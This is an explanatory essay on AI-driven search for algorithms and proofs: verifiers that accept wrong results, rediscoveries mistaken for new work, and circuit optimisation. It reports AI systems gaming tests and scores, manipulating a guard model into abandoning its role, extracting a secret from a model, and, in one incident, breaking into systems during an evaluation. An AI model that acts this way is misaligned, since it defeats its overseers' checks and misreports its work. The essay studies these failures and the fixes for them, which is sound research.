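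Researchers still use Sakana AI's original archive of about 30,000 kernels for comparison, but they no longer trust its "correct" labels without checking. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a filter that reviews the fastest kernel labeled correct for each of 59 problems. If the kernel exploits the benchmark or merely calls PyTorch, the filter rejects it and reviews the next fastest. This review is possible only because Sakana AI published the kernels as well as their scores.

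### Tests that cover too little

Testing a kernel on one input configuration can miss faults, and so can running it only once. Wafer, a start-up that works on GPU kernels, describes a faulty kernel that its checks had accepted. The kernel requested more fast memory than the processor had and read whatever data lay beyond the limit, so its outputs could be close enough to the right answer on one run and different on the next. Wafer now runs kernels repeatedly and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. This check may reject some correct kernels, because adding decimal numbers in a different order can change the last digit.

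A verifier can also leave a whole class of inputs untested. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leaves exactly one uncovered square in every row and column of an $n \times n$ grid. The prompt asked for a method that works for every $n$, but programs were scored only on values of $n$ that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for every perfect square, but the one they plotted was inconsistent for other values of $n$. Judged by its score alone, that program would have seemed to solve the whole problem. Georgiev and colleagues did not claim a general solution, and they point out that the search never rewarded one.

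Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score without achieving the goal behind the score, and sometimes while harming that goal. A second set of tasks that the search never sees can expose it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this method to study thousands of search runs on GPU kernels and algorithms.

### Scorers that the candidate can influence

The memory exploit in the CUDA Engineer was possible because the kernel ran where it could affect the program checking it. The standard fix is to separate the two, as Lean's Comparator does for proofs. This is harder when the scorer is a language model that has to read the candidate's output.

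Verifiers accepted wrong or worthless results in two experiments by Georgiev and colleagues in which AlphaEvolve's programs could call other language models. In the first, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function by putting simple questions to a model that had been given the function and told never to reveal it. Evaluating one program took hundreds of these calls, so they used a very cheap model, and the search found phrasings that made it output the formula. After that, the best programs were the ones that got the formula this way fastest. Restricting the model to "yes" and "no" stopped this, although the model still gave many wrong answers.

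The second experiment was a logic puzzle about three doors and three guards, some of whom lie. A program could ask two questions and then had to choose a door, with a top prize of \$110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that wins the top prize every time if the guards follow their rules. That strategy averaged only \$83 because the cheap models playing the guards could not follow convoluted questions. AlphaEvolve then tried simpler wording, and later manipulation. Its final question told the guard to abandon its assigned role, and scored a perfect \$110.

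In this case a false negative came first. False negatives usually only slow a search, but here the verifier marked down a correct strategy, and the score could then be raised only by attacking the verifier. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in coding, shows the same pattern. It contains nine problems whose tests contradict the problem statement or accept only one of several valid answers. Models exploited the tests much more often on these problems than on the others. A verifier that wrongly rejects good candidates can therefore also lead to more false positives.

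### Approximations that hide an error

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried with AlphaEvolve was to find a function $f$ that makes this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}.$$

The numerator measures how well $f$ overlaps with shifted copies of itself. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can never exceed 0.411. The scoring program estimated the integrals by evaluating the functions at a limited number of points. When AlphaEvolve could propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited this estimate and received an impossibly high score.

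To fix this, they suggest allowing only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The overlap of such a function with its shifted copy changes linearly as the shift moves between multiples of that width, so a finite sum gives the exact minimum. They did not rerun this problem, but the same restriction gave new records on several closely related ones.

Elsewhere they changed the arithmetic instead. One problem required finding the last point where a function changes sign. They wrote a fast verifier, which they call leaky, using ordinary decimal arithmetic, and a slower one using exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use extended precision and exact fractions throughout.

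A verifier can safely tolerate a small numerical error if a theorem guarantees that an exact solution exists nearby. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. The spheres in the numerical solution overlapped slightly, but a simple mathematical result shows that an overlap below about $10^{-20}$ can be removed. No such result yet covers the new spherical designs. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere whose average matches that of the whole sphere for every polynomial up to some degree. The researchers accepted any set with an error below $10^{-8}$, and they describe the results as high-precision candidates that still need a proof. Some of these sets would beat the published records if exact designs exist nearby.

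### Scores that measure the wrong thing

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve appeared to beat a proven optimum. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined. For each share $\rho$ of pairs that are joined, a known curve gives the smallest possible share of triples that form triangles. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving one point on or above this curve. The scoring program connected neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area was better.

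However, the true curve bulges above the straight line between certain points. At $\rho = 1/2$ a graph can have no triangles, and at $\rho = 2/3$ the minimum share is $2/9$. Halfway between them, at $\rho = 7/12$, the line is at 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible. All the graphs were valid, but the lines between them fell below the true minimum.

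Georgiev and colleagues noticed the error because the area was smaller than the known optimum. They replaced the lines between points with a bound that always holds, because removing pairs never creates triangles and adding pairs raises the triangle share by at most three times the increase in $\rho$. Under the new score, a gap between two points increased the area instead of reducing it, and the search converged to the correct curve.

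The same type of mistake is common where the score is supposed to measure resource use. KernelBench's processor overhead and the flaw in Google's elliptic-curve checker that let Trail of Bits certify a false gate count are both examples. Often the score is accurate but is a poor proxy for the real goal. Zhang and colleagues wanted solvers for logic puzzles with thousands of variables, which are too slow to test routinely, so in one run they scored solvers by their success on puzzles with 320 variables. The starting solver could already handle 453 variables, so the score had little room to improve, and after 62 new designs the limit was still 453. With a graded score written by a language model, the same search reached 905 variables in the same number of designs.

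### Specifications that permit something useless

A candidate can also satisfy every stated condition and still be worthless. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. A search for a counterexample can get close by crowding corners together until the distances are almost equal. Georgiev and colleagues prevented this by dividing each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so that crowding raises the error. They also looked for infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another. Rounding errors at enormous distances could have let nearly parallel cylinders pass the check, so they required every contact to lie inside a cube of side 100. Both safeguards required people to anticipate how a search might go wrong, which is easier for a familiar kind of problem.

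Quantum specifications that don't tie the gate count to the circuit are also defects of this kind, as are weakened theorem statements in Lean. These defects are hard to catch because the verifier is working correctly.

Even a correct result on a sensible problem can suggest something false. Georgiev and colleagues searched for sets of $N$ numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime, with few distinct sums and products. A standard construction keeps both counts to roughly $N^{3/2}$. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets did slightly better, which looks like progress on a well-known problem. They analysed the program and concluded that the advantage was an artefact of size. The construction resembles an old one whose exponent is

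$$2 - \frac{c}{\log\log N}$$

for some constant $c$, and this approaches 2 as $N$ grows. But it does so extremely slowly, because $\log\log N$ is about 2.3 for these sets and only about 5.4 when $N$ is $10^{100}$. No test at a practical size would have revealed the problem.

### How often models exploit faulty tests

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the rate with tests that no correct program can pass. It took short algorithmic problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software from SWE-bench, and used a language model to change the tests so that they contradicted the written task. For example, if a function should return 2 for some input, the changed test might expect 3. The models being tested were told to follow the written task and report faulty tests, so any pass counted as cheating.

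When one value in each problem was altered to make it impossible to pass without cheating, GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others often wrote code that recognised the test inputs or interfered with the comparison of outputs.

Zhong and colleagues also tried several countermeasures. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on a LiveCodeBench version with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the corresponding SWE-bench version. Letting the model stop and ask for a person lowered the 54% to 9%, but this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero for the models they tried, but those models then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

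The benchmark's own check can accept broken tests. Zhong and colleagues kept an altered test only if both the official solution and an unchanged program failed it, but a test file that does not run also meets this condition. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that the alterations had broken the test files in 54 of 348 SWE-bench tasks of one type and 66 of 348 of the other, and some no longer compiled. A model that repairs such a file is not clearly cheating. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *CheatBench*, that models may fix inconsistent tests and openly say so. These objections make the exact percentages doubtful, but they do not account for code that recognises particular test inputs.

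Phan and colleagues therefore use tasks that look possible and leave an improper shortcut available. In one mathematical task, the agent must prove an open conjecture on its own, but a file in its workspace leads to a supposed proof. Opening the proof counts as cheating. For some of the agents they tested in September 2026, the table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent took such a shortcut.

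| Agent | Mathematical research | Software engineering | Average of ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 0 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 53 | 70 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 15 | 78 |

Most of these shortcuts involve reading someone else's answer rather than getting a verifier to accept a wrong one. This is a separate danger in a search for new results, because a copied proof can be correct, and a sound verifier will accept it.

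Other measurements from 2026 also vary widely. *BAITBENCH* (2026) covers machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, such as test data that overlap with the training data. Judges classified 57.1% of the submissions as reward hacking, and telling the models to produce valid results lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from twenty coding tasks that recent Claude models no longer reward hack. The results for Claude Fable 5.1 suggest that this conclusion applies at most to coding, and perhaps not to every model.

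A very low exploit rate offers little protection in a long search. If each proposal has a 1% chance of exploiting a hole in the verifier, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of 500 independent proposals will do so. In practice, the 1% may be an average across tasks, with a few vulnerable tasks accounting for nearly all the risk. Training models to behave better only delays an exploit if the verifier has a hole, so preventing one requires closing the hole.

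### Whether repairs can keep up

Some developers treat each exploit as a useful bug report. Wafer argues that every run is an opportunity to test its defences. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin of Poolside, a company that trains coding models, recall that one of their models gained 20% on a software benchmark over a weekend, enough for first place. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, so they suspected an exploit. They soon found that the task files still contained the projects' version history, which was easy to fix.

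Repair can also be automatic. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a computer's command line. Leading models could exploit 323 of them (16%) from the task description alone. The researchers propose a loop that alternates between attacking a verifier and repairing it. If the attacker is as capable as the proposer, its exploits should be representative of those the search would find.

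The opposing view is that stronger models find flaws in verifiers faster than people fix them. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that exploits now tend to take more steps, and more complex ones. Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they had found a way to. They also point to an incident in which reward gaming contributed to OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems during an evaluation with reduced safeguards. Fixing the scoring function would not have contained the break-in.

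The trend varies by developer. In the 2025 experiments, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, and Claude Opus 5.5 now has by far the lowest average in *CheatBench*. Greater ability makes more exploits possible, but how often a model uses them also seems to depend on its training.

These cases suggest that repairing a verifier works better when the condition for acceptance is mathematical. Replacing the straight lines with a proven bound removed all errors of that kind, and using exact fractions removes rounding errors. A stronger proposer cannot bring back either kind of error. With GPU kernels and other software, each new test blocks the exploits it was written for but leaves an unknown number of others. Lange and colleagues had to identify the contaminated tasks before they could measure how much of their speedup was false.

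In both settings, people fix a verifier only after someone notices an error. The errors here were noticed because the triangle score fell below a proven optimum, the CUDA kernels were implausibly fast, and Poolside's model overtook much larger ones in a weekend. Open problems have no known optimum to check a result against, and a kernel that falsely appeared 8% faster would probably not have attracted attention on X.

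## Rediscoveries of known algorithms

Rediscoveries are a natural way to test a search because researchers can compare its result with an answer already known to be the best, which they can't do for an open problem. But researchers use "rediscovery" to mean three different things, and each supports a different conclusion.

In a *planned test*, researchers choose a problem with a known answer and see whether the search reaches it. Success shows that this combination of proposer, verifier and budget can produce an answer of that difficulty. Failure is also informative, because a better answer is known to exist. An *overlooked precedent* is a result that its finders announce as new before someone points to an older one. It adds little to what people know, but if the system worked it out unaided, it is as good a sign of ability as a new discovery. *Recall* means that the answer was in the model's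 training data, in the prompt or on a web page the model opened. It shows that the model can remember or find a result, which is often useful, but it is almost no evidence about the search.

The model may have recalled a known result, whether the result is reported as a success in a planned test or as a discovery. The verifier can't detect recall because it receives only the candidate. For example, a cap set of 512 points passes the pair check whether the search built it or the model copied it from the FunSearch paper.

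### AlphaEvolve on problems with known records

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on the rest. The matches are hard to interpret. Novikov and colleagues point out that many of the best known constructions are probably already optimal, in which case no search could beat them. But those constructions were also published, so the language model may have known some of them.

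Georgiev and colleagues give more detail on their 67 problems, some solved and some unsolved. They report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. They also report its failures, including those on problems they tried only briefly. The table gives examples of all three outcomes.

| Problem | Best result from elsewhere | AlphaEvolve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
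| Lowest energy of 282 electrons on a sphere | 37,147.294418 | 37,147.294418 | Matched |
| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.9121 | 2.8945 | Improved |
| Smallest set of whole numbers whose differences cover 1 to $n$ (size squared, divided by $n$) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | Improved |
| Largest possible gap between the closest two of 200 points on a sphere | 0.26099 | 0.26082 | Missed |
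| Set with many differences but few sums (exponent) | 1.2715 | 1.21 | Missed |
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s with discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 200 | Missed |

The last problem asks for the longest sequence whose running total stays between −2 and 2, even if one reads only every second term, every third term, and so on. Mathematicians know that the maximum length is 1,160, so this was a planned test, and AlphaEvolve failed it by a wide margin. A hint about the form of good sequences raised its result to a length of 380. AlphaEvolve also needed code for a classical construction to improve the result on differences covering 1 to $n$.

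The failure on sums and differences is more surprising, because a program of a few lines could generate the best known construction. It consists of all points with non-negative whole-number coordinates that add up to at most half the dimension. AlphaEvolve did not find it in a few hours without hints, so a search over programs may not find an object even if it has a short description.

A search can also beat a record without finding the best answer, as happened with one of the 67 problems. The task is to write $N!$ as a product of $N$ whole numbers, with the smallest of them as large as possible. For example, $5! = 120 = 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 5$, so the smallest factor can be 2. Georgiev and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a program by the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, and in some runs let AlphaEvolve start from that program's answers. They list 20 values of $N$ for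 which AlphaEvolve did better. Mathematicians later computed the exact optimum for all 20, and AlphaEvolve had reached it for 10. For $N = 460$, Sutherland's program gave 135, AlphaEvolve gave 138, and the optimum is 141.

Some of the improved records did not last long either. In another problem about sums and differences, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and mathematicians then reached 1.1731 with methods closer to the original ones. How often a search beats the record therefore depends partly on how much effort people had already put into the problem. Georgiev and colleagues similarly think that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

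Georgiev and colleagues planned one test around an expected answer that turned out to be wrong. They thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality true for every polynomial whose roots add up to zero, and they asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that rule out all the other pairs. The polynomials it found ruled out fewer pairs than expected. When the researchers inspected them, they saw that part of their argument relied on a bound that is exact only when all the roots have the same size. An odd number of real roots cannot all have the same size and add up to zero, unless they are all zero. The search would not have exposed this mistake if it had only reproduced the expected answer. The researchers then proposed corrected inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved.

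### Signs of recall

Georgiev and colleagues discuss, for several problems, how much of this record comes from the language model's memory. The Hausdorff–Young inequality limits how large a function's Fourier transform can be relative to the function itself, and the Gaussian, or bell curve, reaches this limit. AlphaEvolve had to find a function that brings the ratio of the two sizes as close to the limit as possible. It proposed the Gaussian immediately or after one or two rounds, whatever the prompt contained. Georgiev and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model recognised the ratio and recalled the answer. An ordinary optimisation program would have returned a list of numbers close to a bell curve, without the formula. The same happened with two other classical inequalities.

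The Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality went differently. Its best constant is

$$\frac{11+\sqrt{61}}{12} \approx 1.5675.$$

Georgiev and colleagues rewrote the maximal inequality problem in terms of two finite lists of numbers, and the language models did not seem to connect this version with the published results. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080, which is above the 1.5 that mathematicians had for some time conjectured to be the answer, but well short of the true value. This result does not establish that AlphaEvolve solves only the problems it remembers, because the maximal inequality is also a harder problem. Natural guesses such as the Gaussian are not optimal, so a search might have fallen short here even if memory played no part in the other cases.

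Two further tests disguised a well-known problem. The block-stacking problem asks how far a stack of $n$ identical blocks can lean over the edge of a table. The answer is

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)$$

block lengths, which already exceeds one full block for $n = 4$. The prompt contained a scoring function that never mentioned blocks or tables. AlphaEvolve still found the right solution after one or two rounds. The model's notes first derive a rule for each position from the constraints in the code, and mention the harmonic numbers (the sums in the formula) only in the next round. This looks like a derivation, though a model that recognised the problem could have written the same notes.

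For the other test, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve only the hint that a hidden score was related to number theory. The score was a lower bound on how common prime numbers are, relative to the standard estimate. AlphaEvolve identified the Möbius function, a basic tool of the field, as important and reached 0.938. The nineteenth-century mathematician James Joseph Sylvester had reached 0.9926 by a method of the same type, and the true value is 1. Disguising a problem does not remove a model's general knowledge of the field, which is hard to distinguish from recall of a known solution.

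The same doubt applies to some of the better results. AlphaEvolve built small four-dimensional Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) in arithmetic modulo a prime. Outside a three-dimensional part of the space, its construction matched a published one, up to trivial changes of variable. Georgiev and colleagues call this a great example of AlphaEvolve finding deep structure, especially since they had not given it the paper. But the paper could have been in the language model's training data, and examining the construction can't rule that out.

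### Searches without a language model

A search with no language model cannot recall an algorithm from a paper, so its rediscoveries do not raise this doubt. However, its designers can build much of the answer into the search.

Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum circuit optimization with AlphaTensor*, describe AlphaTensor-Quantum, which learns by reinforcement learning to reduce the number of T gates in a quantum circuit. T gates are expensive on error-corrected quantum computers. For the relevant part of a circuit on $N$ qubits, each T gate corresponds to a list $u$ of $N$ bits, and together the T gates determine a three-dimensional table of bits:

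$$\mathcal{T}_{ijk} = \sum_r u^{(r)}_i\, u^{(r)}_j\, u^{(r)}_k \pmod 2.$$

Two circuits with the same table do the same thing, apart from operations that need no T gates. Finding a circuit with fewer T gates therefore means producing the same table from fewer lists. The system treats this as a game. In each move, it chooses a list, subtracts the list's contribution from the table, and loses one point. The game ends when every entry is zero. Every finished game gives a correct circuit, so the rules serve as the verifier. The penalty is smaller when several moves together form a Toffoli gate, which can be built with fewer T gates than those moves would otherwise need.

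One task was multiplication in finite fields, which is used in cryptography. Here the system found circuits that resemble Karatsuba's method from the early 1960s. To multiply $a_1x + a_0$ by $b_1x + b_0$, the obvious method needs four products. Karatsuba's needs three, because

$$a_1b_0 + a_0b_1 = (a_0+a_1)(b_0+b_1) - a_0b_0 - a_1b_1,$$

and the two products on the right that are subtracted are needed anyway. Applied repeatedly, the method multiplies inputs of length 2, 4 and 8 with 3, 9 and 27 products instead of 4, 16 and 64. For fields whose elements are 2, 4 and 8 bits long, AlphaTensor-Quantum's circuits use 3, 9 and 29 Toffoli gates. So it matched the recursion exactly at the two smaller sizes and came close at the third. It produced a separate circuit for each size, and people recognised the pattern in the counts.

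Ruiz and colleagues call this the most efficient quantum algorithm reported so far for the task, because simple translations of Karatsuba's method into quantum circuits add overhead. But Iggy van Hoof had already published a quantum version of the method in 2019 that needs no extra qubits and whose Toffoli count grows at the same rate. The result is still good evidence about the search, since the system had no text from which to copy either version. The system also recovered the best human designs for some arithmetic circuits used in Shor's algorithm and for circuits that simulate molecules.

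Kerenidis and Cherrat (2025), in *Quantum Agents for Algorithmic Discovery*, trained small circuits with adjustable angles to rediscover two well-known quantum algorithms. The first was the quantum Fourier transform, on 4 and 6 qubits. The trained circuits agreed with the ideal transform to about one part in a million. The reward was this agreement, so the agents had to find a circuit for a transform that people had already specified, not to discover that the transform is useful. One layer of the circuit template also already had the layout of a Fourier transform circuit for qubits that interact only with their neighbours, a pyramid of two-qubit gates with single-qubit gates along one edge. After training, all the other layers could be set to zero. Kerenidis and Cherrat then identified the pattern in the angles and extended it to any number of qubits themselves.

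Kerenidis and Cherrat's second example is Grover's algorithm, which finds a marked item in an unsorted list with fewer queries than any classical method. This example is stronger than the first because the reward was only the probability of finding the marked item and didn't describe Grover's steps. With one query, the agent reached a probability of 0.999999 for four items, where the optimum is 1, and 0.781249 for eight items, where the optimum is 0.78125. The trained circuits perform Grover's two operations, apart from harmless changes of sign. For eight items and two queries, they fixed the steps learned earlier and trained only the last one. The number of queries was set in advance, so the agent had to discover only what to do before and after each query.

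Bourdais, Gnanasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Algorithms with Computational Language Processing*, supplied more of the known algorithm in advance. Their search arranges ready-made steps in order, and for this problem those steps were the gates of Grover's algorithm. It found a version with nearly half the usual depth and the same number of queries. The standard circuit flips every qubit twice in each round, and the new one avoids this by flipping them all once at the start. Bourdais and colleagues argue that training biases language models towards existing algorithms, while a search over basic steps is free to explore. But supplying the gates of Grover's algorithm left this search few alternatives, and they acknowledge that the choice of steps biases the result.

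### Forty-eight multiplications

The best-known argument over whether an AI result was new concerns AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices. Strassen's method for 2-by-2 matrices, applied first to blocks and then within each block, uses $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues presented it as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. They report new records for 14 matrix sizes, including this one.

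Critics soon pointed out that people had known how to do this with 46 multiplications since 1970. The idea goes back to Shmuel Winograd, who published a method in 1968 that needs exactly 48. Each entry of the product is a sum of four terms, and he grouped them in pairs using the identity

$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = (a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1) - a_1a_2 - b_1b_2.$$

The right side has three products instead of two, but $a_1a_2$ depends only on a row of the first matrix and $b_1b_2$ only on a column of the second, so each can be computed once and reused for a whole row or column of the answer. Each of the 16 entries needs two mixed products, which makes 32. Each of the four rows and four columns needs two more products, which brings the total to 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970 with a method that requires division by 2, and Andreas Rosowski removed that requirement in 2019.

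Whether AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method is a rediscovery, and a poor one, depends on whether the entries commute, that is, whether $ab = ba$. In Winograd's identity, multiplying out $(a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1)$ gives the term $b_2a_2$, while the answer needs $a_2b_2$. These are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices, so the identity fails when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods always keep the entries of the first matrix on the left, so they work on blocks.

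A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix can be split into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, five times over. Multiplying two such matrices then takes $48^5$ multiplications with AlphaEvolve's method, about 255 million, and $49^5$ with Strassen's, about 282 million. Winograd's method requires entries that commute, which blocks generally don't, so it has to treat the whole matrix at once. Its formula $n^3/2 + n^2$ gives about 538 million. Commutative methods can still help at the last level, where the entries are plain numbers, but they then save a fixed fraction of the multiplications only once, instead of a little at every level.

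The critics were right about the literal wording. Complex numbers commute, and a method from 1970 can multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with fewer than 48 multiplications. The result was still new among methods that work on blocks, such as Strassen's algorithm. The verifier checks equations that never assume $ab = ba$, and it can confirm that the method is correct and uses 48 multiplications. It could not settle the dispute, because a claim to a record also depends on which older methods are used for comparison.

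The method's complex coefficients were a separate limitation. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so using the method on matrices of ordinary numbers would at first lose a factor of three. Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves only 2% per level of recursion, so making up the loss would take 54 levels, which requires a matrix with more than $10^{32}$ rows. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic solved this by converting AlphaEvolve's method into one whose coefficients are ordinary fractions. The converted method works in any number system that allows division by 2. Arithmetic modulo 2 does not allow it, but AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system without a language model, had already found a method with 47 multiplications for that case in 2022.

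| Method | Year | Multiplications | Number system | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 1968 | 48 | Any in which $ab = ba$ | No |
| Strassen, applied twice | 1969 | 49 | Any | Yes |
| Waksman | 1970 | 46 | $ab = ba$, with division by 2 | No |
| Rosowski | 2019 | 46 | Any in which $ab = ba$ | No |
| AlphaTensor | 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
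| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic | 2025 | 48 | Any with division by 2 | Yes |

None of these methods is the fastest in theory for very large matrices. Repeated use of the 48-multiplication method takes about $n^{2.792}$ operations, compared with $n^{2.807}$ for Strassen's. Mathematicians have long known methods with an exponent near 2.37, although these are impractical. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For the 4-by-4 case, this result on its own implies only that a method that works on blocks needs at least 23 multiplications ($4^{9/4}$, rounded up).

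### Solutions that were already in the literature

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, claimed on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had publicised the work, acknowledged that the solutions came from the literature but defended the search as valuable in itself. The search was useful, because old solutions can be hard to find when their authors used different terminology or never mentioned Erdős,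 and finding them made the site more accurate.

A stricter verifier would not have prevented the mistake, because the solutions were correct. Lean would have accepted a faithful formal version of each one. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows how much access to published answers can raise the number of problems solved under the same verifier. It gave seven AI agents 40 mathematical problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026, with up to three hours for each. Each proof had to pass two Lean-based checkers. Without access to the literature, the agents solved between 0 and 7 problems each. With access to the live web, the best agent solved 27. Of the 181 successes with web access, 167 came from attempts in which the agent had opened a page with a known solution.

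One of the problems, Erdős 152, already had a public Lean proof by a Google DeepMind system. Agents without live web access failed to solve it in all 28 attempts. Agents with access solved it in 11 of 14 attempts, each time after opening the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to the proof. Anyone who saw only the accepted proofs would have taken a score of 27 out of 40 as a sign of remarkable research ability.

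The low scores without the web probably understate what AI can do. Several agents tended to give up within minutes, and telling GPT-6.1-sol to continue raised its score from 2 to 7. The test also did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Even so, most of the successes without the live web were on three problems that people had solved with short constructions.

A model without web access may still be recalling a solution. The solution may have appeared before the model's training ended, or an AI system from the same company may have produced it. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solved problems in the full benchmark. Yao and colleagues therefore also report each model's score without the problems affected in either way. GPT-6.1-sol solved 4 of the 15 problems that remained for it.

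Later models have solved Erdős problems that really were open. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 5.6 Pro models with many of them. But rediscoveries are still easily confused with new results. The same paper lists AlphaEvolve's tile arrangement for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad among the improvements on known results, although the people who set the problem knew the answer. Establishing that a result is new still requires searching the literature, and lists of open problems are a weak substitute. Yao and colleagues collected 12,151 problem records and labelled about half of them open, but they took that label from the original source. For another 46%, the source gave no current status.

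## Circuit optimisation in chips and quantum programs

In circuit optimisation, people already know what the circuit must compute and usually have a working version. A more efficient circuit that passes an exact check is therefore useful even if the model took every idea in it from the literature. The size of the improvement is harder to establish because it depends on which earlier circuit researchers compare it with and how they measure efficiency. Either choice can change the reported gain severalfold.

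### Circuits for chips

Engineers describe a chip's logic in a language such as Verilog, specifying the values the circuit computes and stores at each clock tick. A synthesis tool then translates this description into logic gates and simplifies them.

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the matrix-multiplication unit of Google's machine-learning chip, the TPU. Engineers had already optimised this circuit heavily, and the goal was to reduce its area and power consumption without changing what it does. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removes some unneeded bits. Any final proposal had to pass robust verification, and the TPU's designers confirmed that the new version was correct. Google then integrated it into an upcoming TPU.

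However, the synthesis tools that process the code later had independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the benefit comes from improving the source code early in the design process. They give no figure for the area or power saved. The result shows that AlphaEvolve can make a correct change to real hardware code, but it is weak evidence that the search makes better chips.

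CircuitMind, which Qin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Circuit Generation*, describe, leaves the synthesis tool's optimisation out of the comparison on purpose. It consists of six language-model agents that plan, write, review and test circuits built from five basic gates. One of the agents compiles each circuit and simulates it on a set of tests. The 28 tasks come from Turing Complete, a computer game whose players compete to build efficient circuits. A correct circuit with $G$ gates and delay $D$ scores

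$$\frac{1}{G+D}.$$

The ten best human players scored between 0.095 and 0.125 overall. With CircuitMind, five of nine language models reached this range, hence the claim that 55.6% of implementations match or exceed top human experts. One of the five, the small model Qwen2.5 7B, produced a correct circuit in only 29% of its attempts. The overall score is a geometric mean in which a failed task counts as 0.00001, so failing even a few of the 28 tasks would have pulled the model's score far below the range. Its score of 0.105 therefore seems to reflect only its successes.

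The gains over the same models without CircuitMind are also hard to interpret. On one task, DeepSeek-V3's circuit went from 96 gates to 8 with CircuitMind. Qin and colleagues had switched off the synthesis tool's standard optimisations to measure the models' own logic. That is reasonable for comparing models, but an ordinary tool might have removed many of the 96 gates by itself.

In *RTLScout*, the Huawei researchers Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues (2026) tested how far conventional optimisation gets on its own. Their main task was a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit floating-point numbers. During the search, every candidate had to pass about 18.9 million selected input pairs, under half a percent of the possible ones. They then simulated each of the best designs on all $2^{32}$ pairs, about 4.3 billion, and compared the results with a reference model. This final check let the search use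 a fast, incomplete test without the risk of reporting an incorrect design.

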